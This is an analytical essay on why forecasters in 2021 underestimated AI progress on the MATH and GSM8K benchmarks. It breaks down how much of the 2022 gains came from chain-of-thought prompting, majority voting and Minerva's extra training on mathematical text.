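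Lifland's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were both far off, but he finished slightly above the middle of the 2022 leaderboard. This suggests that most participants missed by about as much as he did, although the ranking also covers other questions. The MATH result also led him to move his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033.

Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group that had won the first two seasons on INFER. He chose them for their record and their interest in AI. They gave about a one in four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be higher than 50.3%.

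The 50.3% result arrived four years before 2026, the year for which Samotsvety had placed it at the 75th percentile. Steinhardt presumed that it would have been much further into the tail of a forecast for 2022. He never asked Samotsvety for one, so this is a guess, although a safe one. Samotsvety's median for 2026 was therefore below 50.3%, while the Hypermind crowd's median for 2025 was 52%, so the specialists with the better credentials expected slower progress than the crowd did. By January 2025 the record on MATH was at least 94.8%.

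The Samotsvety forecast and Lifland's own may not be independent checks, because Lifland was a member of the group.

Barnett's question on Metaculus opened on 13 December 2021, before chain-of-thought prompting was public, and asked for the best MATH score by 2025. About 75 people made forecasts. The final median was almost exactly right at 95.05%, with half the probability between 92.9% and 97.2%. But people could keep updating until the question closed on 1 January 2025, by which time the answer was nearly known. Only the median from the first weeks would show what Metaculus users expected in 2021, and no known account of the question reports it.

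### How much to blame the forecasters

Steinhardt himself raised three complaints about the forecasts: the prizes were small, the entry form restricted people's distributions, and forecasters who mostly work on geopolitics may have lacked the right skills. He found all three plausible but still thought that progress had been surprising. Steinhardt (2022) again described progress as much faster than predicted in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, an invited talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning.

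The prizes were tiny, and $8 was too little to motivate someone to spend a day reading about language models. But Steinhardt paid Samotsvety a high hourly rate, and their forecasts were no closer to the actual result.

The entry form is a more serious problem. On some questions Hypermind capped the standard deviation, which limited how widely a forecaster could spread the probability. Lifland thought the caps were arbitrary and said that all of his forecasts would have had much longer tails without the form's limits. Calibration is hard to judge under these limits, because a 90% interval doesn't show a forecaster's real uncertainty if they couldn't make it as wide as they wanted. The spread of the combined forecast also partly reflects how far people's medians differed, which makes it a weaker measure of how unsure each person was.

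For MATH in 2022, though, the cap did not limit Lifland's forecast, since he said later that he had not used the maximum spread. He lacked a way to combine two different scenarios in one forecast, which Metaculus allows. Combining them would have helped because a single bell curve centred on 12.7% would need a standard deviation of about 23 points to have 50.3% at its 95th percentile. That curve would put 40% of its probability below 6.9%, even though the record already stood at 6.9% and could not fall.

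Suppose a forecaster could enter two scenarios: an 85% chance that nobody makes much progress and the record ends up between 7% and 12%, and a 15% chance that somebody makes a serious attempt and the record ends up between 25% and 70%. The median of this combined forecast is about 10%, which is lower than the crowd's, but its 95th percentile is 55%. The result would have been inside the 90% interval.

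The form made Lifland's MATH forecast worse, but with a better form his forecast would probably still have been too low. He thought he would have given more weight to high scores, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a better form would have brought the result inside his interval. His tails on Metaculus were also too short on average, even though Metaculus let him combine scenarios.

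The forecasting form may also have affected the medians. One participant recalled that Hypermind displayed the current score next to each question. The participant guessed that this pulled less informed forecasters' predictions towards that score, but nobody has tested this.

Steinhardt's reply on skill was that the forecasters could not have been missing any obvious expertise, since they had done better than he had and probably better than the typical machine learning researcher. This is his weakest reply, because it compares them with people who never wrote down a forecast. He later seemed less sure of it himself, commenting that these particular forecasters "seemed not super good at AI questions" or had not tried hard enough. In the same comment he repeated that the AI-focused forecasters he had consulted were surprised too.

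Samotsvety is the best evidence that the problem went beyond Hypermind, though it is only one group. Its forecasters were well paid, were interested in AI and had Elicit, a tool that let them draw any distribution they liked, so none of the three complaints applies to them. A reasonable reading is that the contest's intervals were too narrow partly because of the form, and that its medians were too low because hardly anyone who made a numerical forecast in 2021 expected a score near 50% so soon.

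### What researchers expected

There is no registered sample of researchers' forecasts for MATH from 2021. The field was probably taken by surprise, as people often say, but the evidence consists of one professor's published reaction, some remarks in conversation and a few bets.

Steinhardt's reaction is the best documented. In August 2021 he wrote that he had expected MATH to be quite hard for AI in the near future, and that the crowd's prediction of more than 50% by 2025 was "a big update" for him. He said he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half the problems and "super-impressed" by one that solved 80%. The crowd's trend seemed to imply 80% by about 2028, which struck him as wild. He gave no number of his own, so his accuracy can't be scored, but he clearly thought the forecasts were on the high side, and they turned out to be much too low.

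From there he reasoned that the median machine learning researcher's forecast would probably have been too low by even more than his own. He considered himself somewhat more optimistic about the speed of progress than that researcher, and some of his students thought he was much more optimistic. The argument is sensible, but it depends entirely on one person's impression of his colleagues. He had also helped to build the benchmark, and people who try to build a hard test are likely to think it is hard.

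Steinhardt's one supporting anecdote was that when his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. He said he had been somewhat worried about this too. A year later, he described the expert opinions he had in mind as informal hallway conversations, and suggested that experts might do better if someone asked them for numbers and paid them for accuracy.

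In the months before Minerva, a few people made forecasts or bets on related questions. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his opponent disagreed about how soon AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had given success a 16% chance, and his opponent gave 4% to a claim about the hardest problem. Both thought success unlikely, but the olympiad is much harder than MATH, and two people are too few to represent forecasters in general.

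In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, published in April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. One of the milestones that would count against Barnett and Besiroglu was a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator. Two people took the bet. When someone asked about Minerva's result a few months later, the reply was that it had caused a significant update, although it was still unclear how the model had done on the hardest problems. Barnett, who had also written the Metaculus question, conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

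## Experiments that show what raised the scores

The median forecast for MATH in June 2022 was 37.6 points too low. The largest measured gain on MATH came from training a model on more mathematics. Better use of existing models explains most of the gains on GSM8K, so a common explanation for the forecasting error, that people in 2021 failed to anticipate chain-of-thought prompting, fits GSM8K better than MATH.

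Several papers from 2022 tested one change at a time, such as a change to the prompt or the training text. Their results allow only a rough division of the gains, because the changes made each other more effective.

### Two prompts for the same model

Wei and colleagues wrote eight solved problems in two versions and put one version or the other in front of each new GSM8K problem. This is one of the eight, slightly reworded:

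| | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. How many does he have? | The same |
| Answer | The answer is 11. | Roger starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6 more. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |

The largest PaLM model solved 17.9% of GSM8K with the plain prompt and 56.9% when the examples in the prompt included their working. These figures come from a later revision of the January 2022 paper.

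The exact wording mattered fairly little. On LaMDA, an earlier Google model with 137 billion parameters, the plain prompt scored 6.5% and the chain-of-thought prompt 14.3%. Versions with the working written by two other people scored 15.5% and 17.6%. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%, and examples picked at random from the GSM8K training set scored just under 13%.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps help. To see whether extra computation alone explained the gain, they had LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer. It scored 6.4%, no better than with the plain prompt. To see whether the worked examples help by reminding the model of things it already knows, they moved the working to after the answer, and LaMDA scored 6.1%. It scored 5.4% when it wrote only an equation. At least in this model, the benefit came from working through the problem in words before answering.

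In one of the paper's examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping pong game and 25% more in the next 20. The answer is his total score. When LaMDA gave only an equation, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. The equation is wrong, and so is the arithmetic, since the left side equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. When the model wrote out the steps, it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second period and added the first 4 to get 9.

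Later work suggests that few subjects gain as much from chain-of-thought prompting as mathematics does. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports that, across 14 models and 20 datasets, writing out the steps helped mainly with math and logic. On MMLU, answering directly was almost as accurate unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The MMLU record also beat the contest's forecast, but chain-of-thought prompting probably had little to do with that.

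The new prompt raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 39 points over plain prompting, to 56.9%, but this was only about two points above the best result of 2021. Cobbe and colleagues had reached 55% with a verifier and GPT-3 models finetuned on written solutions, from which the models had learned to write out their steps. The advance was in reaching about the same score with eight examples in a prompt instead of 7,500 training problems and a second model.

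### Why small models did not benefit

Wei and colleagues ran both prompts on models of many sizes. These are some of their GSM8K scores:

| Model | Parameters | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
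| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and scored slightly lower than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues found that writing out steps began to help at around 100 billion parameters, although the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained 20 points in their tests.

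In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted the wire to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. Wei and colleagues read 45 of the smaller model's wrong answers and found that 20 came from misunderstanding the problem and 18 from leaving out a single step. The largest PaLM fixed a substantial share of both kinds of error.

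Small models could learn to write useful steps through finetuning, but not from the eight examples in a chain-of-thought prompt. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 20.6% after finetuning on written solutions, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version in the table scored 2.4% with that prompt. The finetuned model had a calculator, but that accounts for little of the gap, because a calculator added only 1.7 to 3.5 points to the models Wei and colleagues tested with one.

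Training also matters among models of the same size. Wang and colleagues gave the same chain-of-thought prompt to two successive OpenAI models, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002, which they list as versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The older model scored 14.6% on GSM8K and the newer one 60.1%, presumably because OpenAI trained them differently.

This complicates any claim that the models of 2021 already had the ability and only needed the right prompt. Even with majority voting added, code-davinci-001 reached 23.4%, below the 35% that finetuning alone had achieved. A researcher who had invented both methods early and tried them on that model might have concluded that they weren't much use.

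### Voting, and one added sentence

To test majority voting, Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions to each problem with the same prompt as before. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The 56.5% baseline is 0.4 points below the figure from Wei and colleagues for the same test. The newer OpenAI model rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, and UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, rose from 4.1% to 7.3%.

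Weighting the votes by the probability the model assigned to each solution didn't help; PaLM scored 74.1% with weighting and 74.4% with a simple count. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities, so the probabilities didn't distinguish them. Agreement between separate attempts was a better sign of a right answer than the probability of any one attempt.

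In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the solved examples from the prompt. Their method prompts the model twice. The first prompt gives the problem followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its reasoning. The second prompt repeats that text, including the reasoning, and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", after which the model writes a number.

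Adding this sentence to the prompt raised the GSM8K score of text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples with steps raised it to 48.7%, so the sentence alone produced about four fifths of that gain. On the largest PaLM model, the sentence raised the score from 12.5% to 43.0%, and to 70.1% with voting.

Kojima and colleagues provide the best evidence for the elicitation account. The sentence they added to the prompt contains no mathematics and no worked example, so the models already had whatever ability they used to reach 40%. But these models were from 2022, and the comparison between the two code-davinci versions suggests that earlier ones had much less of that ability.

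### Minerva's extra training

For MATH, the key comparison is between PaLM and Minerva. Lewkowycz and colleagues made Minerva by training PaLM further on a dataset that included mathematical text, with 17.5 billion tokens from web pages and 21 billion from about 1.2 million scientific papers. They kept formulas intact when cleaning the text, so the training data contained expressions such as $e^{\pi i} + 1 = 0$ in full. Web pages and papers each made up 47.5% of the training mix, and general text from PaLM's original training made up the other 5%.

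The largest model trained on only 26 billion tokens of this mix, which is less than one pass through it and about 3% of the 780 billion tokens on which Google had first trained PaLM. The 62-billion-parameter model trained on 109 billion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 164 billion, or roughly four passes.

| Test and size | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
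| MATH, 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| MATH, 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| MATH, 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| GSM8K, 8 billion | 4.1% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| GSM8K, 62 billion | 33.0% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K, 540 billion | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

The prompts for both models contained worked solutions, so every score in the table includes the effect of writing out steps. The smallest Minerva had about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, and it beat the crowd's median forecast of 12.7% for MATH even with a single attempt per problem.

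On GSM8K, the extra training raised the middle-sized model's score by 19.4 points but the largest model's by only 2.3. Presumably the largest PaLM's original training had already covered most of the mathematics in grade-school problems. Competition problems require more mathematics, and the same extra training nearly quadrupled the largest model's score on them.

Some of Minerva's gain probably came from learning to read and write mathematical notation rather than learning to solve problems. But when Lewkowycz and colleagues finetuned the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH's own training problems, which are in exactly the right format, it reached only 5.6%. Finetuning Minerva on the same problems gave no improvement. Minerva also did reasonably well on other tests. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 57% on Poland's national mathematics exam, matching the 2021 national average, and the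 largest version scored 65%. The team found little sign that Minerva had memorised answers.

A proper control would be a copy of PaLM with the same amount of further training on ordinary text. For the largest model, that would mean about 3% more of the kind of text it had already seen, which seems very unlikely to have raised its score by close to 25 points.

The largest model had fewer samples to vote over on MATH than the other two, but this lowered its accuracy very little, because voting over 64 samples gives about 97% of the accuracy that voting reaches with many more. The 62-billion-parameter model got the right answer in at least one of its 256 attempts on 84.5% of problems, but voting chose the right answer on 43.4%. The 84.5% includes lucky guesses with bad reasoning, and after allowing for them the team put the figure at more than 68%.

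The more lenient grader was worth about one point.

### Dividing up the gains

For the largest PaLM, the published scores give this breakdown:

| Change | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps in the prompt | +38.6 (64%) | not measured |
| Majority voting | +17.9 (30%) | +16.7 (40%) |
| Training on mathematical text | +4.1 (7%) | +24.8 (60%) |
| Total | +60.6, from 17.9% to 78.5% | +41.5, from 8.8% to 50.3% |

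Elicitation accounts for more than 90% of the gain on GSM8K and 40% of the measured part of the gain on MATH. Shares may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

The GSM8K column counts voting before the extra training. In the other order, the training adds 2.3 points and voting 19.7, which is nearly the same. But these two changes are unusual in being so close to independent. Size and written steps are not independent at all, as the two prompts on the smallest and largest PaLM show:

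| GSM8K score | Plain prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The total gain from the top left to the bottom right is 52 points. If the model grows first, size adds 13 points and written steps add 39, or 75% of the total. If the prompt changes first, written steps lose 0.8 points and size adds 52.8, which is more than the whole gain. Both calculations are correct. The total breaks down as

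$$52.0 = 13.0 + (-0.8) + 39.8,$$

where 13.0 is the effect of size alone, −0.8 is the effect of the prompt alone, and 39.8 is a gain that requires both. Any division of those 39.8 points between size and prompt is a convention. Averaging over the two orders, for example, gives 63% to size and 37% to the prompt, but someone who reads only "37%" would have no idea that either change is nearly worthless without the other.

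Something similar happens on MATH if the starting point is the smallest PaLM, at 1.5%, and the end is the largest Minerva with voting, at 50.3%. The published scores allow three orders:

| Order of changes | Larger model | Mathematical text | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, text, voting | +7.3 (15%) | +24.8 (51%) | +16.7 (34%) |
| Text, size, voting | +19.5 (40%) | +12.6 (26%) | +16.7 (34%) |
| Text, voting, size | +24.9 (51%) | +12.6 (26%) | +11.3 (23%) |

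Model size goes from accounting for the smallest share of the score increase to accounting for the largest. These figures may understate the effect of size, since the largest Minerva model had much less of the extra training than the smallest.

Counted from the old record of 6.9%, the move to the largest PaLM added 1.9 points, training on mathematical text added 24.8, and voting added 16.7. Size is counted first to show what the forecasters missed, because bigger models were the one change that the 2021 projections had considered, and because PaLM was a general-purpose model that Google only later adapted for mathematics as Minerva. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva, about a third of GPT-3's size, scored 43.4% with voting, so beating the old record did not require a model larger than those of 2021.

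The breakdown leaves out the effect of written steps on MATH, because the prompt included them from the start and Lewkowycz and colleagues report no score without them. PaLM scored 8.8% with the steps, so they can't have added more than 8.8 points. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues had found that making models write their own steps before answering lowered accuracy on MATH. Written steps may have helped Minerva a lot, though. Competition problems are hard to solve without writing out steps, even for someone who knows the mathematics, so a large part of the 24.8 points may depend on both the training and the steps.

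### How far prompting alone could have gone on MATH

For a forecaster in 2021 who foresaw chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting, but not Minerva's training data, the relevant result would be PaLM's MATH score with voting. Lewkowycz and colleagues do not report that score, but other results allow a guess. For four models that scored between 4% and 17% with one attempt (three on GSM8K and the smallest Minerva on MATH), voting multiplied the score by 1.6 to 1.8. The same increase would take the largest PaLM from 8.8% to about 14% to 16% on MATH.

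That is close to the crowd's median of 12.7%. If the guess is right, the forecasters were roughly correct about what the largest PaLM could do with better prompting, and mathematical text accounts for about 35 of the remaining points.

However, one good piece of evidence suggests that scores could also rise without Google's mathematical text. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, OpenAI's latest public model at the time, and it scored 19.1% on MATH with a single attempt at each problem. GPT-3 had scored 5.2% in 2021, with a prompt that showed only final answers. With voting over several attempts, davinci-002 might have reached 30%.

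The prompt's share of this rise is unknown, because davinci-002 was also a newer model. If its training included a lot of mathematics or computer code, its score partly reflects new data, as Minerva's does. The large gap between the two code-davinci models on GSM8K makes this quite plausible.

A forecaster who knew everything about the new prompting methods might therefore have expected a record between 15% and 30%, which is closer than 12.7% but still at least 20 points too low. To get near 50%, the forecaster also had to expect that a company with a very large model would spend about a month training it on tens of billions of tokens of mathematics before the deadline. That depended partly on what companies would choose to work on, which the forecaster could not have predicted from trends in benchmark scores.

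### From prompts to training

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) raised the record from 50.3% to 69.6%, using a version of GPT-4 with majority voting. They trained the model further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, far fewer than Minerva's 26 billion. They then had it write solutions to MATH training problems and trained it on the ones that ended in the right answer.

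That last stage was meant only to make the model put each step of a solution on its own line, so that people could grade the steps separately. It may also have raised the score, since a similar procedure in 2022, in which a model learned from its own solutions, raised a GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. The 19-point rise over Minerva also reflects a better base model. Lightman and colleagues were comparing verifiers and kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, so their experiments, unlike Minerva's, can't show how much each change contributed.

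Lightman and colleagues tried to recover the right answers that a vote misses by training a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues had trained theirs only on whether the final answer was correct, which rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues instead paid people to label 800,000 individual steps. Their verifier estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 0.60. Choosing the highest-scoring solution raised the model's accuracy to 78.2%.

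The labelled steps included solutions to 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, so this result did not count for the contest. Lightman and colleagues tested on the other 500. A verifier they trained on final answers did only slightly better than voting. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the advantage of grading steps over grading answers at about 8%.

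Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions, but they called it "a natural next step". In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, a program or a verifier grades the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of steps that led to good grades. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the final answers with little computation.

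OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known model trained in this way to reason at length before answering, and other developers followed. In 2022, users got models to write out steps by changing the prompt. o1 and its successors produce long chains of thought by default, and training has shaped how they check their work and when they try another approach.

This also changed what small models can do. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered the GSM8K scores of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By 2025, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 solved nearly 90% of the same problems, after training that included rewards for correct solutions.

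## What was known in 2021 and why the forecasts left it out

Most of the gains in 2022 came from training models on mathematical text, having them write out their steps, and choosing the most common answer from many attempts. Early versions of these ideas were public before January 2022, some in research papers and some in posts by people who had experimented with GPT-3. But the forecasting contest stopped taking entries at the end of September 2021, and some of the best evidence appeared over the next two months.

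| Date | Finding | What it suggested for MATH |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Users get GPT-3 to do arithmetic by leading it through the steps | Faster progress |
| March 2021 | Extra training on math exercises helps GPT-2 as much as a 15-fold increase in size | Faster progress |
| March 2021 | GPT-2 does worse on MATH when it writes a solution before its answer | Slower progress |
| March 2021 | Adding text from a math forum to the extra training does not help GPT-2 | Slower progress |
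| September 2021 | Researchers train a model to generate and rank solutions to word problems | Faster progress |
| End of September 2021 | The contest closes to new entries | |
| October 2021 | On GSM8K, written steps quadruple one model's score, and a verifier is worth a 30-fold increase in size | Faster progress |
| November 2021 | Models calculate much better when they write down intermediate results | Faster progress |

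### Reports from GPT-3 users

According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a web page that collects work on step-by-step prompting, early users of GPT-3 discovered the technique in July 2020. Some of them were playing AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game that ran on the model. GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when they asked directly, but they could get it to solve them by staging a conversation with a fictional character who worked step by step. Other enthusiasts discussed the technique widely. The page was written in 2023 or later, so it is weaker evidence than a record from 2020.

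The post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* describes an early experiment of this kind. Its author asked GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers recursively, which means taking off the first number and adding it to the total of the rest. GPT-3 explained the first step badly but recovered after more prompting. The author then used two copies of the model, one to return the first number and the other to keep a running total. GPT-3 struggled with large additions, and the author twice had to ask for a new response because the model had not given an answer.

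One commenter pasted in a similar question and got a muddled reply. Another expected the demonstrations most likely to spread to be ones that hid how much of the work the human was doing, but saw only a little of that in this one. The post gives no accuracy figures. A forecaster who found it would have learned that leading GPT-3 through steps sometimes helped with arithmetic, but not how often it helped or whether it would work on competition problems.

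In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak observes that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before the paper on chain-of-thought prompting, and concludes that a public model had been much more capable than anyone thought. This is only partly right for mathematics, because code-davinci-001, one of the older GPT-3 models, solved 14.6% of GSM8K with a chain-of-thought prompt.

### The evidence in the MATH paper

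The March 2021 version of the MATH paper was the most relevant source for forecasters, and it contained evidence on both mathematical training and written steps.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on their extra mathematics exercises raised the largest GPT-2's score on MATH by 1.4 points, from 5.5% to 6.9%. They compared this to the effect of a 15-fold increase in model size. In a later version of the paper, the smallest GPT-2, after the extra training, scored about the same as a finetuned GPT-3 with 130 times as many parameters. These multiples sound impressive mainly because increasing model size improved MATH scores so little.

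The exercises were also repetitive. 100 computer scripts generated about 5 million of them, roughly 50,000 each, and about 100,000 more came from 693 types of Khan Academy exercise. Minerva later trained on web pages and scientific papers, which are much more varied.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried ordinary mathematical writing once, adding about 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from the forum Math StackExchange to their exercises and training the 0.3-billion-parameter GPT-2 on both. The model scored 6.0% on MATH, compared with 6.2% when trained on the exercises alone. That difference is ten problems out of 5,000, well within chance. The team still concluded that their exercises were more useful than diverse real-world mathematics. The experiment can't support this, because it never tested the forum text by itself. Anyone who accepted the conclusion would have dismissed the kind of data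 that later produced the largest measured gain on MATH.

The finding that writing out steps lowered accuracy was better supported. Half of GPT-2's finetuning examples paired a problem with only its final answer and half with a full solution, so the model could be prompted for either. The largest GPT-2 scored 6.9% when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. The gap is 80 problems, more than three times its standard error, so writing solutions first probably did hurt this model's accuracy.

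The paper's introduction presents this as a finding about "models", but the experiment used only the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. GPT-3's prompt showed only final answers, so it did not write out its steps. A forecaster had to read the experimental section closely to notice that the paper had no evidence on whether written steps would help a large model.

Hendrycks and colleagues suspected a snowballing effect, in which a mistake early in a solution throws off everything after it. They also wrote that written solutions might raise accuracy once models became more reliable. *NN Inner Monologue* has a simple model of the same idea. If each step is right with probability $p$ and any mistake ruins the answer, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

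$$p^n.$$

If a model gets each step right 55% of the time, it will solve a five-step problem 5% of the time. At 80% per step it will score 33%, and at 99% it will score 95%. A model that already scores 6.9% by answering directly would therefore need to get each step right about 59% of the time before writing out five steps improved its score. This formula is a simplification, since models sometimes recover from mistakes or guess correctly, but it shows how the same instruction can hurt a weak model and greatly help a moderately better one.

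In another experiment in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the 0.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 an entire correct solution except for the final answer, and it still got only about 40% of the answers right. Part of the reason is that some solutions leave a real calculation until the end. Still, a model that so often fails to finish a correct solution is unlikely to benefit from writing its own.

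The finding therefore reflected GPT-2's limitations more than the value of written steps. Size alone doesn't explain those limitations, since Gemma 3 later scored 48.0% on MATH with only 1 billion parameters, presumably while writing out its working. GPT-2 wasn't reliable enough at each step, and either better training or more parameters can provide that reliability.

### What came out after the contest closed

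In October 2021 the GSM8K paper reported the opposite result. Cobbe and colleagues finetuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write full solutions, and it scored 20.6%. When they finetuned it to give only the final answer, it scored 5.2%. Some of that drop probably came from losing the calculator, which worked only inside written solutions, but a calculator adds only a few points.

The model was four times the size of the largest GPT-2 and the problems were much easier, so a reader could not tell which difference had reversed the result. If the easier problems were the reason, the reversal would mean little for MATH.

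Cobbe and colleagues also found that a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a finetuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. They described the verifier's benefit as equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size. Choosing the answer by a vote among the verifier's top-ranked solutions improved accuracy further. The best number of solutions to include was three to five with 100 attempts and about 30 with 3,200 attempts. When only the top-ranked solution counted, accuracy rose up to about 400 attempts and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

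"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" predicted that verifiers would also work well on harder mathematics. It cites two earlier papers that ranked many attempts, one from 2020 on storytelling and one from September 2021 on word problems. It also mentions a 2017 collection of 100,000 problems with written solutions, but describes its quality as poor.

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen et al., November 2021) gave language models a "scratchpad", a space to write intermediate results before the answer. To add 29 and 57, for example, the model writes that 9 + 7 makes 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, and then the answer, 86. The researchers finetuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned the task and could partly extend it to nine and ten digits, while even the largest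 model failed without one.

They also tested evaluating polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 when x is 1, and predicting the output of a short Python program.

| Task | Model and method | Answering directly | With a scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 137 billion parameters, few-shot | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | 8 billion parameters, finetuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Computer-generated programs | 137 billion parameters, few-shot | 11% | 26.5% |
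| Computer-generated programs | 137 billion parameters, finetuned | 20% | 41.5% |
| Programs written by people | 137 billion parameters, finetuned on 374 tasks | 10% | 5% |

The scratchpad worsened results on the programs written by people (last row), and they improved only with additional training data. The 26.5% also depended on a change to the grading, because the model kept using the wrong name for the final variable and would have scored close to zero under the original rule. Someone who ran that test carelessly would have concluded that scratchpads were useless.

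The scratchpad results were much stronger evidence than the 2020 user reports, but the tasks were still simpler than competition mathematics. Nye and colleagues designed the steps for addition and polynomials by hand and acknowledged that doing this for every new task was not ideal. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the original scratchpad as a supervised training method, although Nye and colleagues also reported few-shot results. Two months after the scratchpad paper, Wei and colleagues showed that a few examples in ordinary sentences were enough to get a model to write out its steps.

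Five researchers on the scratchpad paper, including Andreassen, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, later worked on Minerva. Some people at Google therefore knew much more in the autumn of 2021 than anyone entering a forecasting contest, and may have had reason to expect a higher score.

### What a careful reader could have calculated

A forecaster who had read all of these papers in late 2021 could have combined their results by converting everything into model size, as the papers did. The starting point would be the largest GPT-2, whose score already reflects the extra mathematics training. The forecaster could then allow for a model as large as PaLM and count a verifier as another 30-fold increase in size. Extending the GPT-2 line that far gives a MATH score of about 12%, and an S-shaped curve through the same data gives about 15%. This forecaster would have known about most of the important ideas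 and still arrived close to the crowd's median of 12.7%.

Another approach is to carry over the relative gains from GSM8K. Written steps almost quadrupled the 6-billion-parameter model's score there, and a verifier raised the largest GPT-3's score from about 35% to 55%, a factor of 1.6. Applying both gains to the 6.9% score on MATH gives about 43%. That is much closer to what happened, but it requires ignoring the only direct test of written solutions on MATH, where they lowered the score.

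Both calculations are reconstructions, and neither is obviously more sensible. The evidence could justify a forecast of 12% or 43%, so forecasters had good reason to give a wide range but not to be confident in 43%.

### Explanations for the miss

Hardly any of the forecasters published their reasoning, so the explanations below are hard to test. Several could be true at once.

The forecasters may have extended the trend of a single method. One commenter did this at the time in an online discussion of GPT-3's arithmetic, estimating that a model would need about 400 trillion parameters to master five-digit multiplication. Someone replied that the estimate was fair but assumed no improvement in the model's design, such as a change in how it splits numbers into pieces. Nye and colleagues later put a space between digits so that the model would see each one separately, and with a scratchpad,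 models of at most 1 billion parameters learned to add eight-digit numbers. Addition is easier than multiplication, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but it shows how quickly a change of method can make such a calculation irrelevant.

The contest forecasters must have expected better methods, because their medians were far above the GPT-2 line. They may have assumed that these methods would arrive gradually. Notes from a few forecasters would settle this, particularly if any had considered a sudden jump and decided it was unlikely.

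The small-model experiment on written solutions may also have misled people. Steinhardt, who co-wrote the MATH paper, knew about the experiment and expected the benchmark to be hard. If the paper discouraged its readers, people with a strong interest in AI should have been more pessimistic than the crowd, since they were more likely to have read it. Lifland and Samotsvety were more pessimistic, but they also differed from the crowd in other ways, and neither is known to have cited the experiment.

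A third explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The forecasters saw a record of 6.9% on MATH and predicted 12.7%. Comparing odds rather than percentage points makes for a fairer test because it adjusts for different starting scores. On MMLU, which started at about 50%, the forecasters expected the odds of a right answer to grow by a third, and the odds doubled. They expected the odds on MATH to double, but those grew almost fourteenfold. The error was larger on the benchmark that started near zero, as one would expect from anchoring. However, MATH was the only one of the four benchmarks that started there, and the forecast for 2025 was 52%, far above 6.9%.

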